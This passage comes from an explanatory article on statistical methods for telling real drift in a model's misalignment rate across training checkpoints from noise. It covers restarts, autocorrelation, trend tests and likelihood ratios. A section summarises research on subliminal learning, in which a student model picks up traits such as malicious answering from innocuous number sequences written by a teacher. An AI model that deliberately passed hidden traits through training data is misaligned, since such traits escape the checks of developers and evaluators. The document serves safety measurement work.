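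The copies need the optimiser's state as well as the weights. Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and a copy that starts without them takes different steps even on the same batches. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, found that disturbing these averages changed later updates about as much as disturbing the weights.

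Their experiments also show that the spread can depend strongly on the checkpoint. They trained a 77-million-parameter language model for 5,000 steps, restarted pairs of copies from ten checkpoints, disturbed one copy in each pair by a relative amount of about one part in 100,000, and trained both on identical batches. After 200 steps, the two copies' updates differed by 96% of an update's length when restarted from step 2,000, but by only 4% when restarted from step 4,000. After 1,000 steps, the copies from step 2,000 disagreed on the most likely next word in about 27% of cases, compared with 1 to 1.5% for those from step 4,000. Two other seeds also had sensitive and stable checkpoints, but at different steps.

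The average scores barely moved. In one comparison from the sensitive checkpoint, 28 of 200 answers changed on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, while accuracy stayed at exactly 56%. Fourteen answers must have become right and fourteen wrong. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, accuracy would typically have moved by 2.6 points, so the balance was partly luck. A misalignment rate could also stay the same while the results on as many prompts changed, which would reduce the benefit of comparing checkpoints on the same prompts.

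Keeping the batches identical makes the noise floor too low, however, because ordinary runs with different seeds get different batches. When Liu and colleagues changed the batch order, the updates differed by about 143% of an update's length, close to the 141% (√2) expected of two unrelated vectors of equal length. The loss on unseen text differed by about 0.5 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), compared with less than 0.06 for the tiny disturbances. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) note the same problem with their own restarts, which also keep the batches fixed, and credit the version with independent batches to earlier work by Frankle and by Fort.

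The point of restart matters because training is most sensitive at the beginning. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test predictions after a single weight was changed early in training, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. Kwok and colleagues found that this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, but their stability in fine-tuning varied widely between tasks, and more pre-training made some language models less stable. Starting from a pre-trained model therefore doesn't guarantee a stable fine-tuning run.

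For the constructed example, the experiment takes about as much training as the original run. Ten copies trained for five checkpoint intervals each need 50 intervals, and the whole run had 49. If the wander comes from the batches, its spread across copies should be about 1.3 points after one interval and 2.0 after five. With 200 answers per evaluation, evaluation noise raises these to 2.5 and 2.9. A standard deviation from ten copies has a relative error of 24%, so that growth would be too small to detect. With 5,000 answers per evaluation, the spreads would be 1.3 and 2.0 and the growth would probably show, but measuring all ten copies at those two points would take 100,000 answers. An internal reading suits this experiment better because rereading a checkpoint with the same prompts adds almost no noise.

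Restarts also miss any variation that arises before the checkpoint. All copies inherit the same initial weights and early batches, and if the model sees each example only once, they can only reorder the examples that remain. Restarts can show that training was pushing the model steadily in one direction at checkpoint 25, but not that a different seed would have brought the model to a similar checkpoint. Restarting from several points in the run captures more of the variation, but soon takes nearly as much compute as new runs.

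### Checkpoint noise on 30 benchmarks

The largest published measurement of this kind concerns capabilities rather than alignment. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied which benchmarks let developers choose between training datasets by testing small models. They trained 20 one-billion-parameter models from scratch, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, evaluated them on 30 benchmarks throughout training, and then compared four measures of noise.

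| Source of noise | Measure | R² with noise in the last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Spread across ten models, each score averaged over its last checkpoints | 0.82 |
| Data order | The same, for ten models with different data orders | 0.86 |
| Whole run | Average size of the change between neighbouring checkpoints, minus the average net gain | 0.95 |
| Last checkpoints | Standard deviation of the last *n* scores, divided by their mean | – |

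R² here is the squared correlation across benchmarks. Benchmarks that are noisy by one measure are noisy by the others. This was enough for Heineman and colleagues to adopt the last measure, which they chose because it requires no extra training. But the correlation doesn't show that the four noises are equally large. R² would be 1 even if different initial weights always produced three times as much noise as neighbouring checkpoints. It is therefore still unclear whether a curve's own noise can stand in for the differences between seeds.

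On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, a billion-parameter model's scores spanned 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints. Thirty independent scores typically span about four standard deviations, so this range corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points. In the constructed example, 30 checkpoints would span about 12 points. Much of the difference comes from the way the tests work. A multiple-choice score calculated from the model's probabilities barely changes when researchers evaluate the same checkpoint again, so nearly all of the movement on ARC Challenge is wander.

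Adding questions to a benchmark does not stop its score from wandering between checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues compared six benchmarks by size, and the one with the most checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise was a set of about 30,000 questions they had generated. A set of 300 questions from an easier science test was less noisy. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, also had high checkpoint noise. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, explains that the developers dropped BoolQ after measuring the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model. Models tended to swing between favouring the more common and the less common answer, so a small shift in that tendency changed many answers together. A misalignment metric whose grader applies one sharp threshold could behave in the same way.

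Heineman and colleagues tested how many checkpoints such an estimate needs by drawing random subsets from 30 checkpoints of a larger model. For most benchmarks, the estimate from 20 checkpoints came within 20% of the value from all 30 at least 95% of the time. This overstates the accuracy of 20 checkpoints, because each subset contained two thirds of the 30 it was compared with. An estimate from 20 independent points comes within 20% of the true value only about 78% of the time, and less often if the points are correlated.

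In the same test, 17% of the random subsets of five checkpoints gave a standard deviation more than double the value from all 30. This happened for MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and for two averages of many tasks. Any particular checkpoint also has about a 17% chance of being among five drawn from 30, so a single outlier probably supplied most of the measured noise. Researchers should look at the individual points before trusting a standard deviation, and re-evaluate any checkpoint that looks strange.

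Two of the choices in *Signal and Noise* suit alignment curves poorly. It estimates noise from the last checkpoints, but most training recipes reduce the step size towards the end, so these checkpoints may fluctuate less than the ones where the drift occurred. It also divides by the mean, which makes benchmarks comparable but is unreliable for a metric that starts near zero, such as an internal reading measured relative to its value before fine-tuning.

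### What averaging checkpoints gains

Heineman and colleagues tested whether averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints improves decisions. They measured the share of pairs of training datasets that small models rank in the same order as large ones. With small models of 60 million parameters and large ones of a billion, averaging at both sizes raised this share from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of all 30 benchmarks. On most single benchmarks the share changed by less than a percentage point, and on several it fell slightly. Averaging also lowered the error in forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 20 of 30 benchmarks. Smoothing helped predict the final ranking from unfinished runs at almost any point in training.

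These gains are modest, and slow wander is a likely reason. *MaP* (2025), which averages the weights of neighbouring checkpoints instead of their scores, shows analytically that averaging *N* checkpoints divides the variance of the noise by *N* if the noise is approximately independent between checkpoints. In the constructed example, the wander persists across checkpoints, so averaging the scores of five neighbours reduces the noise from 3.0 points to only 2.0, compared with 1.3 if all the noise were independent. A smoothed curve therefore looks more convincing than it should, and researchers should compute the estimates in this section on the unsmoothed points.

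### Continuous metrics in place of yes-or-no counts

A yes-or-no metric discards information, because an answer that barely passes counts the same as one that passes easily. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with bits per byte, the negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. They compared signal-to-noise ratios, where the signal is the largest difference between any two models in a group and the noise is the variation among the last checkpoints. Both are divided by the mean score.

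| Benchmark | Ratio with the usual score | Ratio with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 |

The largest gains came on tasks that small models almost always fail, where accuracy stays near zero while the probability of the right answer is already rising. Bits per byte also ranked datasets better on 90% of the benchmarks and gave better forecasts for larger models on 73%. But a less noisy metric can still be a worse guide to what people care about. The forecast error rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test, and from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy quiz questions.

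For a misalignment rate from a grader like Rao and colleagues', the simplest change would be to average the same 0-to-100 marks instead of counting those below a threshold. In a favourable case, the marks follow a bell curve, the worst 10% count as misaligned, and training shifts the whole curve without changing its width. The average of 200 marks would then detect the shift as well as a count over about 580 answers. Another option is a margin between two fixed answers, like Nadaf's, which needs no sampled answers.

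The evidence for this comes from capability benchmarks, and it may not carry over to misalignment. Misalignment can appear as a few very bad answers among hundreds of unchanged ones, so the average mark may hardly move while the count of bad answers doubles. A margin also responds to changes in style or confidence that don't affect the model's answers. Researchers should therefore keep the count on the plot beside the continuous metric, at least until they have checked on several checkpoints that the two move together.

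A continuous metric would also leave the wander in place, but it would make its structure much easier to see. If the metric removed all evaluation noise from the example, the autocorrelation between neighbours would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and the von Neumann ratio would fall from 1.2 to 0.4. The lag plot would then start near zero, so a returning wander would be distinguishable from a random walk within the first few lags.

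## Testing a trend that is no larger than the scatter

In the constructed example, the fitted line rises by 3.0 percentage points and the points scatter around it by 3.0. The ratio of drift *D* to scatter *s* can't show whether the drift is real, because it ignores the number of points. The scatter describes how far a single point typically falls from the line, while the line averages over all the points. With enough independent points, even a trend much smaller than the scatter can be very strong evidence of a real drift, although a trend as large as the scatter is very weak evidence if there are only ten.

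### The slope test for independent points

Number the checkpoints *t* = 1 to *n* and let *b* be the slope of the fitted line. If the deviations from the line are independent, the standard error of the slope is

SE(*b*) = *s* / √(Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²)

where *t̄* is the average of the checkpoint numbers. For evenly spaced checkpoints the sum equals *n*(*n*² − 1)/12. The drift covers *n* − 1 intervals, so *b* = *D*/(*n* − 1). Dividing the slope by its standard error gives

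*z* = (*D*/*s*) √(*n*(*n* + 1) / (12(*n* − 1))) ≈ (*D*/*s*) √(*n*/12)

The table shows the result when the drift equals the scatter. The last column is the chance that independent noise with no trend would produce a slope at least this far from zero in either direction.

| Points | *z* | Chance without a trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 34% |
| 20 | 1.4 | 19% |
| 50 | 2.1 | 4% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.4% |

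If the example's 50 points were independent, the drift would barely pass a significance test at the conventional 5% level. It would still be hard to see, because a line with this slope explains only about 8% of the variance in the points.

Quicker comparisons use less of the data. The difference between the last point and the first has a standard error of √2 × *s*, so a drift equal to the scatter gives *z* = 0.7 however many checkpoints lie between them. The range of the curve is no better a guide, because fifty independent points with no trend typically span 4.5 times the scatter. In the example, that is 13.5 percentage points, more than four times the drift.

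A *z* of 2.1 is also fragile. If the true drift equals the scatter, the measured *z* varies between runs around 2.1 with a standard deviation of about 1, so nearly half of runs would fail the test despite having a real trend.

### What autocorrelation does to the test

The checkpoints in the example are not independent. When the model's rate is above the line, it tends to stay there for several checkpoints, and a high stretch near the end tilts the line upward. The fitted slope is still correct on average, but it varies more between runs than the formula implies.

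The simplest correction assumes first-order autocorrelation, in which each deviation is *r* times the previous one plus new independent noise. The correlation between points *k* checkpoints apart is then *rᵏ*. In a long series, this multiplies the variance of the slope by

1 + 2(*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …) = (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)

so *z* has to be divided by the square root of this factor. For 50 points with a drift equal to the scatter, *z* falls from 2.1 to 1.2 at *r* = 0.5 and to 0.7 at *r* = 0.8.

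Ignoring serial correlation causes many false alarms. Kirchner (2001), in *Data Analysis Toolkit #11*, a set of teaching notes on environmental data, simulated series of 100 points with no trend. At a correlation of about 0.5, a slope test gave false alarms in roughly 30% of the series at the 5% level and about 7% at the 0.1% level. At a correlation of 0.9, the false alarm rate could exceed 50%. Longer series make the problem slightly worse because the uncorrected standard error shrinks too fast. Kirchner also plots two series of pure noise with a correlation of 0.9. One looks like a decline followed by a climb, and the other looks like a smooth wave.

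The example needs a larger correction than its logged autocorrelation of 0.4 suggests. Half of the variance is evaluation noise, which is independent and so has a factor of 1. The other half is wander with a correlation of 0.8, which gives a factor of 1.8/0.2 = 9. The average factor is 5, so dividing *z* by √5 gives 2.08/2.24 = 0.93. A run with no trend would produce a slope at least this steep about a third of the time. Equivalently, the drift has a standard error of 3.2 points rather than 1.4, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.3 to 9.3 points.

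Putting the logged lag-one correlation of 0.4 into the first-order formula would give a divisor of only 1.53 and a *z* of 1.36. This divisor is too small because the formula assumes that the correlation fades too quickly. It assumes 0.4, 0.16 and 0.06 at the first three lags, while the example has 0.4, 0.32 and 0.26. Evaluation noise halves the correlation at each lag but does not make the wander fade any faster, so the wander can be slow even when the lag-one correlation is modest.

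Matalas and Sankarasubramanian (2003), in *Effect of persistence on trend detection via regression*, derive the slope's variance for several kinds of noise found in river flow. One of them, the ARMA(1,1) process, has the same pattern of correlations as evaluation noise plus first-order wander. From their results, the factor for a long series is

1 + 2*r*₁² / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the logged correlations at lags one and two. The example's values give 1 + 2 × 0.16/0.08 = 5 again. With 50 real points, however, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.14, and the formula divides by the difference between them, which may come out near zero or negative. It is safer to measure the evaluation noise separately by evaluating one checkpoint again.

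These factors are limits for long series and are too large for short ones. At 50 points, the exact factor for first-order noise is 2.76 instead of 3 when the correlation is 0.5, and 9.65 instead of 19 when it is 0.9. For the example, it is 3.8 instead of 5, which would raise *z* to 1.06. But estimates from real data err in the other direction, because the fitted line follows some of the wander, which makes both the scatter around it and the autocorrelation of the residuals too low. Kirchner puts the shortfall in autocorrelation at about 0.05 for moderate correlations in a series of 100 points, and it is larger in shorter series. The limiting factor is therefore a reasonable choice for a quick calculation.

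Kirchner suggests averaging the data over longer periods as a simple remedy. In the example, averaging the 50 points in blocks of five leaves ten points and lowers the uncorrected *z* from 2.1 to 1.4. Neighbouring blocks are still correlated (0.39), and correcting for that brings *z* back to 0.93. Blocks long enough to be nearly independent would leave too few points for a useful test.

Saving checkpoints more often inflates the uncorrected *z*. If the researchers had saved checkpoints twice as often during the same run, it would have risen from 2.1 to 2.9, which looks like strong evidence. The corrected *z* would have barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.94.

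### Random walks and long memory

The wander in the example returns to the line. If it were a random walk instead, even small steps could produce the drift. With steps of 0.6 points, a walk typically travels 0.6 × √49 = 4.2 points over the 49 intervals, so a rise of 3.0 points gives *z* = 0.7. The researchers would hardly notice such steps from one checkpoint to the next, because the typical difference between neighbouring points would increase only from 3.0 points with evaluation noise alone to 3.06 with the walk added.

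An uncorrected slope test is almost useless for a random walk. Without evaluation noise, the drift in a line fitted to a random walk is typically about four times the scatter around the line. With 50 points, a drift that large would usually count as overwhelming evidence of a trend. A drift only as large as the scatter is small for a pure random walk.

Noise can also lie between these cases. In a long-memory process, the correlation between points falls as a power of their distance instead of exponentially, so even points very far apart remain weakly correlated. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, tested the trend in northern hemisphere temperatures from 1856 to 2002 under different assumptions about the noise.

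| Assumed noise | Trend (°C per year) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0045 | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| First-order autocorrelation | 0.0047 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| ARMA(1,1) | 0.0053 | 0.0002 |
| Long memory | 0.0050 | 0.009 |
| Long memory plus first-order autocorrelation | 0.0045 | 0.07 |

The estimated trend hardly changes, while the *p*-value (the chance of a trend at least this large if the noise model is right and there is no real trend) changes by 25 orders of magnitude. Cohn and Lins's result concerns how much a single curve can establish about whether a system has changed. They do not dispute that the planet has warmed, and the case for a human cause draws on much more evidence than this curve.

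They simulated trendless series with long memory of a strength common in river records. The ordinary slope test reported a trend in about half of them. A test corrected for first-order autocorrelation did better, but its false alarm rate still reached five times the intended 5%. The test they designed for long memory kept its false alarm rate close to 5% and lost little power when the noise was independent.

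They suggest that it may be better to admit that statistical significance is meaningless for poorly understood systems. That is too pessimistic for training runs. Unlike climate scientists, who can't rerun the climate from 1856, researchers can restart a run from a checkpoint or train with a new seed. They can then measure how much the metric varies between runs instead of estimating the noise from one series. With only one run, it is sensible to test the trend under several noise models and report the range of results.

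### How long a run has to be

Since *z* depends on the number of points, researchers can work out in advance how long a run must be to reveal a trend of a given size. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, did this for measurements such as atmospheric ozone. They count a trend as detected when it exceeds twice its standard error and require a 90% chance of detecting it. For first-order autocorrelation *r*, the number of years needed is

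*n*\* = [(3.3 *s* / |*b*|) √((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))]^(2/3)

Here *b* is the trend per year and *s* is the standard deviation of the monthly values. The 3.3 is the threshold of 2 plus a margin of 1.3 that gives the 90% chance.

This formula is easy to misuse, because it assumes monthly data and a yearly trend. The slope test contains a factor of √12 that comes from the spacing of the points and has nothing to do with months. With twelve measurements a year, the conversion from months to years happens to cancel it. If *b* is instead the change per checkpoint and *n*\* the number of checkpoints, nothing cancels, and the formula becomes

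*n*\* = [(3.3 √12 *s* / |*b*|) √((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))]^(2/3)

In the example, *s*/*b* is 3.0/(3.0/49) = 49. If the points were independent, the researchers would need 68 checkpoints. Replacing the last square root with the example's √5 raises this to 116, more than twice the length of the run. Omitting the √12 would lower the 116 to 51, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that their run is almost long enough.

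If the slope stays the same, *z* grows with the 3/2 power of the run's length, so doubling the run would raise it from 0.93 to about 2.6. Removing all evaluation noise from the existing 50 checkpoints would raise it only to 0.98. By checkpoint 116, the fitted line would have risen by 7.0 points. Researchers who would want to stop training well before then cannot wait for the slope test to become conclusive.

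The required length is uncertain, mostly because a short series gives a poor estimate of the autocorrelation. For ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that detecting a trend of 0.3% per year takes about 14 years. With only two years of data to estimate the autocorrelation, the 95% interval for that figure would run from 9 to 20 years.

Weatherhead and colleagues also examine sudden jumps, which can come from a change of instrument. A step of unknown size halfway through a record increases the length needed to detect a trend by roughly half. Overlooking the step can be worse, because it can create an apparent trend. At Huancayo in Peru, ozone appeared to fall by 1.07 units a year, about 4.5 times the standard error. When they allowed for a single drop in November 1982, the remaining trend was −0.04 with a standard error of 0.23. Apparent trends in two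 other records, of temperature and ultraviolet radiation, also disappeared. The cause of the jumps was unknown in all three cases.

A new version of the grading model could produce the same pattern in a misalignment curve. Researchers should take the date of the step from their logs, not from the shape of the curve, because a step placed wherever it fits best can also absorb part of a real trend. If they kept the answers, they can avoid the problem by regrading them all with one version.

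### Simulating runs without a trend

Formulas for *z* become awkward when the noise has several parts or the run is short. Simulation is more flexible, and a few dozen lines of code are enough:

1. Fit a line to the real run and record its drift.
2. Estimate the evaluation noise from repeated evaluations, and the size and persistence of the wander from the residuals at several lags.
3. Generate 10,000 artificial runs that have this noise but no trend. For the example, start with a constant rate of 10%, add a random series of wander, and draw the number of misaligned answers out of 200 at each checkpoint.
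4. Fit a line to each artificial run in the same way as to the real one.
5. Count the artificial runs whose lines drift at least as far as the real one, in either direction. Their share of the total is the *p*-value.

With the example's noise, the artificial drifts would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and about 29% of them would reach 3.0 points. This is slightly below the 35% from *z* = 0.93 because the simulation uses runs of the actual length, while the *z* calculation uses an approximation for long runs. A drift would have to reach about 5.5 points to be significant at the 5% level.

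The result depends on the noise model, so the simulation should be repeated with other plausible values. If the wander's correlation between neighbours were 0.6 instead of 0.8, with the same total variance, about 17% of the trendless runs would drift by 3.0 points. At 0.9, about 37% would. The example's drift is unremarkable at any of these values, which is more useful to know than an exact *p*-value from a single model.

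The simulation should also include any choices the researchers made after seeing the curve. If they picked the steepest stretch of the run, they should pick the steepest stretch of every artificial run. If they logged seven independent metrics and tested the one that drifted most, a 5% test on each would find at least one false trend in 30% of trendless runs.

Some researchers generate artificial series without specifying a noise model. *A statistical study of sea ice thickness and coverage* (2025) calculates the power spectrum of the observed series, which measures how much of its variation is fast and how much is slow, and then generates about 100,000 random series with the same spectrum. The *p*-value is the share of these with a trend at least as large as the observed one. This method preserves the autocorrelation, but it works less well for a short run. A fitted slope is most sensitive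 to the slowest fluctuations, and 50 points contain only one or two cycles of those, so their size is very uncertain. The spectrum also depends on whether the researchers first subtract the fitted line. Leaving in a real trend adds it to the slow noise and makes the test too conservative, but subtracting the line also removes some of the slow noise.

### Shuffling, blocks and rank tests on short runs

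In a permutation test, researchers shuffle the 50 scores thousands of times, fit a line to each shuffled series, and check how often its slope is as steep as the real one. Shuffling destroys the autocorrelation, so the test still relies on a noise model, one in which the scores are independent. In the example, the shuffled series would drift by about 1.4 points, and the test would give a *p*-value near 4%.

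The Mann–Kendall test compares every pair of points and counts how often the later one is higher, minus how often it is lower. Its usual form assumes independent points. Romano and Tirlea (2024) prove in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend* that with autocorrelated points, its false alarm rate can stay far from the intended level however long the series is. They correct this by dividing the count by an estimate of its standard deviation that includes the autocorrelation, both for the real series and for each shuffled one. The test is then exact for independent points and approximately right for long series whose correlations fade as points get further apart. *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) develops the same approach for a fitted slope. Neither result guarantees much for 50 points, because the standard deviation depends on the same poorly known correlations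 as before.

Romano and Tirlea's null hypothesis is that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. A random walk is not stationary, so a rejection could mean either a trend or a random walk. They also construct a series that almost always rises from one point to the next but sometimes falls so steeply that it declines over the long term. If a misalignment rate crept up between rare large drops, any test applied to a stretch without a drop would be misleading about the long-term trend.

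Moving whole blocks of neighbouring points preserves some of the autocorrelation. *On Changes of Global Wet-bulb Temperature and Snowfall Regimes* (2019) finds the longest lag at which the correlation is still significant and makes each block one point longer than that lag. It then joins randomly chosen blocks into new series and compares their Mann–Kendall counts with that of the original. The blocks need to be long compared with the span over which the noise stays correlated, but short compared with the series.

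The example cannot satisfy both conditions. With 50 points, correlations below about 0.28 are not significant, so the rule would typically choose blocks of three. Those would reproduce a variance factor of only about 1.7, when the correct factor is 5. Blocks of ten would reach 3.2, but only five of them fit in a run of 50 checkpoints.

Corrections to the Mann–Kendall test have a similar problem. One common correction replaces the number of points with a smaller effective number, estimated from the autocorrelation. Yue, Pilon and colleagues (2002), in *The influence of autocorrelation on the ability to detect trend*, tested it on simulated series with first-order autocorrelation and no trend. It reduced false alarms in most cases, but with 20 or 50 points, false alarms were still much more frequent than the intended 5%.

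Another correction, called pre-whitening, subtracts *r* times the previous point from each point before the test. Yue and colleagues object that this also shrinks the trend, but some shrinkage is part of the correction. With the right *r*, pre-whitening multiplies the slope by 1 − *r* and the noise by √(1 − *r*²), so it multiplies the slope-to-noise ratio by √((1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)), exactly as the slope test requires. Yue and colleagues are right that a trend left in the data inflates the estimate of *r*, so researchers should subtract the fitted line before estimating it.

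Yue and colleagues instead propose removing the trend, pre-whitening the rest, and then adding the full trend back before testing. This reduces the noise but not the slope. In a slope test on the example, with the logged correlation of 0.4, it would raise *z* from 2.1 to 2.3, when the correct value is 0.93. For a run of this length, simulation with several noise models is better than any of these tests because it shows how much the answer depends on the slow wander.

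### Small pushes that add up

Training may have a steady effect even when a test finds no significant trend. A constant push grows in proportion to the number of checkpoint intervals, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number, so the push eventually exceeds the noise. Suppose each interval adds a push of 0.06 points to the model's rate, as in the example's fitted line, and a random step of 0.6. After one interval, the push is a tenth of the noise. After 49, it has contributed about 3 points against a typical random movement of 4.2, and after 400, 24 points against 12.

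How soon the push stands out depends on whether the random part accumulates. In a random walk, the ratio of push to noise grows with the square root of the run's length, so doubling the length multiplies the ratio by about 1.4. If the random part keeps returning to the line, as in the example, doubling the length multiplies the *z* of the fitted slope by about 2.8. In both cases, a run can be too short to reveal a push that would matter later.

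*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, by Liu and colleagues, studies how such small effects can build up into a visible trait. In subliminal learning, an instruction gives a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls or a tendency towards malicious answers. The teacher then writes sequences of numbers that contain no reference to the trait. When researchers fine-tune a "student" copy of the same original model on these numbers, the student can acquire the trait too.

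For each training example, Liu and colleagues calculated the preference gap, which is how much more likely the numbers were under the trait instruction than under neutral ones. Across 1,000 examples, they found correlations of 0.05 to 0.27 between this gap and how far a single update on the example moved the student along a direction representing the trait. They also sorted the data by preference gap into ten groups and trained one student on each group for 200 steps. The correlations between a group's average gap and its student's total drift were 0.77 to 0.85.

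The increase in correlation could come from averaging alone, without small effects adding up during training. One set of correlations compares individual examples, while the other compares averages over groups of about 700, which cancel most of the noise between examples. If that noise is independent, averaging would raise a correlation of 0.18 to about 0.98, and one of 0.05 to about 0.8. The long-run correlations are also imprecise, because with ten groups a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95, and every student was trained with the same seed.

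The paper's theorem is also more limited than the square-root rule. It splits the student's total movement into a part that comes from the preference gaps and a remainder, and shows that the student drifts towards the trait if the first part is larger than the remainder. It does not assume that the remainder is independent from step to step, so it does not guarantee that the remainder will grow more slowly than the first part.

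Better evidence for accumulation comes from students whose teacher was a different model. In the owl experiments, Liu and colleagues tracked 100 updates and found that each student's weights travelled similar total distances whichever teacher had written the data. All three students taught by the same model moved towards the owl preference overall, while five of the six taught by a different model moved away from it. The students differed in whether their updates kept pointing the same way. The early part of a curve could also mislead. Two students based on Google's Gemma model, trained on numbers from other models, had moved towards the owl preference at step 500 but finished on the other side of their starting point.

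## How far such a trend should change one's mind, and what to do meanwhile

A *p*-value measures only how unusual a result would be if there were no trend. To know how far the result should change their minds, researchers also need to know how likely it would be if there were a trend. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if a trend of a given size exists, divided by its probability if there is none.

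Suppose a lasting trend adds *δ* points over the run. If the fitted drift *D* has a standard error SE and its errors follow a bell curve, the ratio is

LR(*δ*) = exp(−(*D* − *δ*)² / (2 SE²)) / exp(−*D*² / (2 SE²))

In the constructed example, *D* is 3.0 points and SE is 3.2.

| Lasting rise over the run (points) | Likelihood ratio against no trend |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 9.0 | 0.27 |
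| 12.0 | 0.03 |

The observed rise of 3.0 points is equally likely under a true rise of 6.0 and under no trend, because it lies halfway between them. It is about 32 times less likely under a true rise of 12.0. The curve is therefore much stronger evidence against a large rise than for a small one.

The ratio is highest when *δ* equals the observed drift. The numerator is then 1, which leaves

maximum LR = exp(*D*² / (2 SE²)) = exp(*z*²/2)

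At the example's *z* of 0.93 this is 1.5 to 1. At 2.08, the value for independent points, it would be 8.7 to 1.

### One update from a prior

Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose the researchers gave a lasting rise a 30% chance before the run, which is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 4.5 to 7, or a probability of about 40%. If they had ignored the autocorrelation and multiplied by 8.7, they would have ended at 79%.

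The 30% is invented, and real teams will disagree about it. A team that fine-tunes on insecure code has more reason to expect a rise than one that fine-tunes on customer-service transcripts, and past runs with similar recipes are the best guide. The example's curve does little to settle such a disagreement. At most, it raises a starting estimate of 5% to 7.5%, and one of 80% to 86%.

Even these small updates are too big, because nobody predicted a rise of exactly 3.0 points. The maximum ratio compares "no trend" with whichever trend fits the data best. If the researchers had expected a rise anywhere between 0 and 12 points, with every value equally likely, they would have to average the ratio over that range. That average is 0.85, so the curve would count slightly against a trend.

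Held (2017), in *What's the evidence?*, notes that knowing the direction of an effect doubles the maximum evidence for it. If the researchers would have been just as interested in a fall, the 8.7 is halved to about 4.4. At *z* = 0.93, there would then be no evidence for a trend, because no alternative that treats rises and falls alike can explain the curve better than no trend does.

### The most that a *p*-value can be worth

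Researchers often have a *p*-value but no particular trend in mind to compare with "no trend". Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, derived a limit for this case. Without a trend, every *p*-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so its probability density is 1. With a trend, small values are more likely, and they describe this with the density *ξp*^(*ξ*−1), where a smaller *ξ* means that the small values are more common. The density at the observed *p* is highest when *ξ* = −1/ln *p*. Substituting this gives the maximum odds in favour of a trend,

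1 / (−*e* *p* ln *p*), for *p* below 1/*e* (about 0.37)

| *p*-value | Maximum odds for a trend |
|---|---|
| 0.35 (the example) | 1.0 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 0.04 (the example if its points were independent) | 3 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 8 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 53 to 1 |

By this measure the example's curve is worth nothing, and even the uncorrected test would give only 3 to 1.

The limit is surprisingly low at *p* = 0.05, as Sellke and colleagues show with a simulation of drug trials. If a drug does nothing, 1% of trials give a *p*-value between 0.04 and 0.05. If it works, at most 3.7% do, whatever the size of its effect, because weak effects rarely give values that low and strong effects usually give lower ones. When half of the drugs tested do nothing, at least 23% of the results near 0.05 come from those drugs, and typically close to 50% do.

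Sellke and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is biased against the hypothesis of no effect, since they chose the alternative that makes the effect look best. The limit exp(*z*²/2) has the same bias. Both limits also depend on the assumptions that the noise model is right and that the researchers would have run the same test whatever the curve looked like.

### Many metrics and unplanned choices

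The chance of at least one false trend at the 5% level is 30% for seven independent metrics and 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% for twenty. The largest of twenty *z*-values will typically be about 2.1, so a *z* of 2.08 is roughly what to expect from the most striking of twenty noisy curves. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of metrics, which for twenty means requiring *p* below 0.0025, or a *z* of about 3.0. This is stricter than necessary when the metrics move together, as readings from the same activations often do.

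Choosing a window has a similar effect. With independent noise, a researcher who tests the whole run, its first half and its second half, then reports the clearest slope, will find a false trend about 14% of the time. A researcher can also choose the starting point. Shea, in *Trend Analysis*, notes that the global temperature record since 1850 includes cooling stretches of 10 to 15 years despite long-term warming, and that the rate of warming depends on the starting date.

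Researchers can also choose when to stop collecting data, and Wagenmakers (2007) warns that someone who continues until the *p*-value is low enough can always get a significant result. For an average of independent data, testing at five evenly spaced times raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%, and testing at ten raises it to 19%. The increase is larger for a slope, because slopes from successive tests are less correlated than averages are.

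A likelihood ratio is more robust if researchers choose the trend size before the run. If there is no trend and the noise model is right, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 to 1 is at most 5%, however often they look. This guarantee doesn't apply to exp(*z*²/2), because its trend size is re-estimated at every look.

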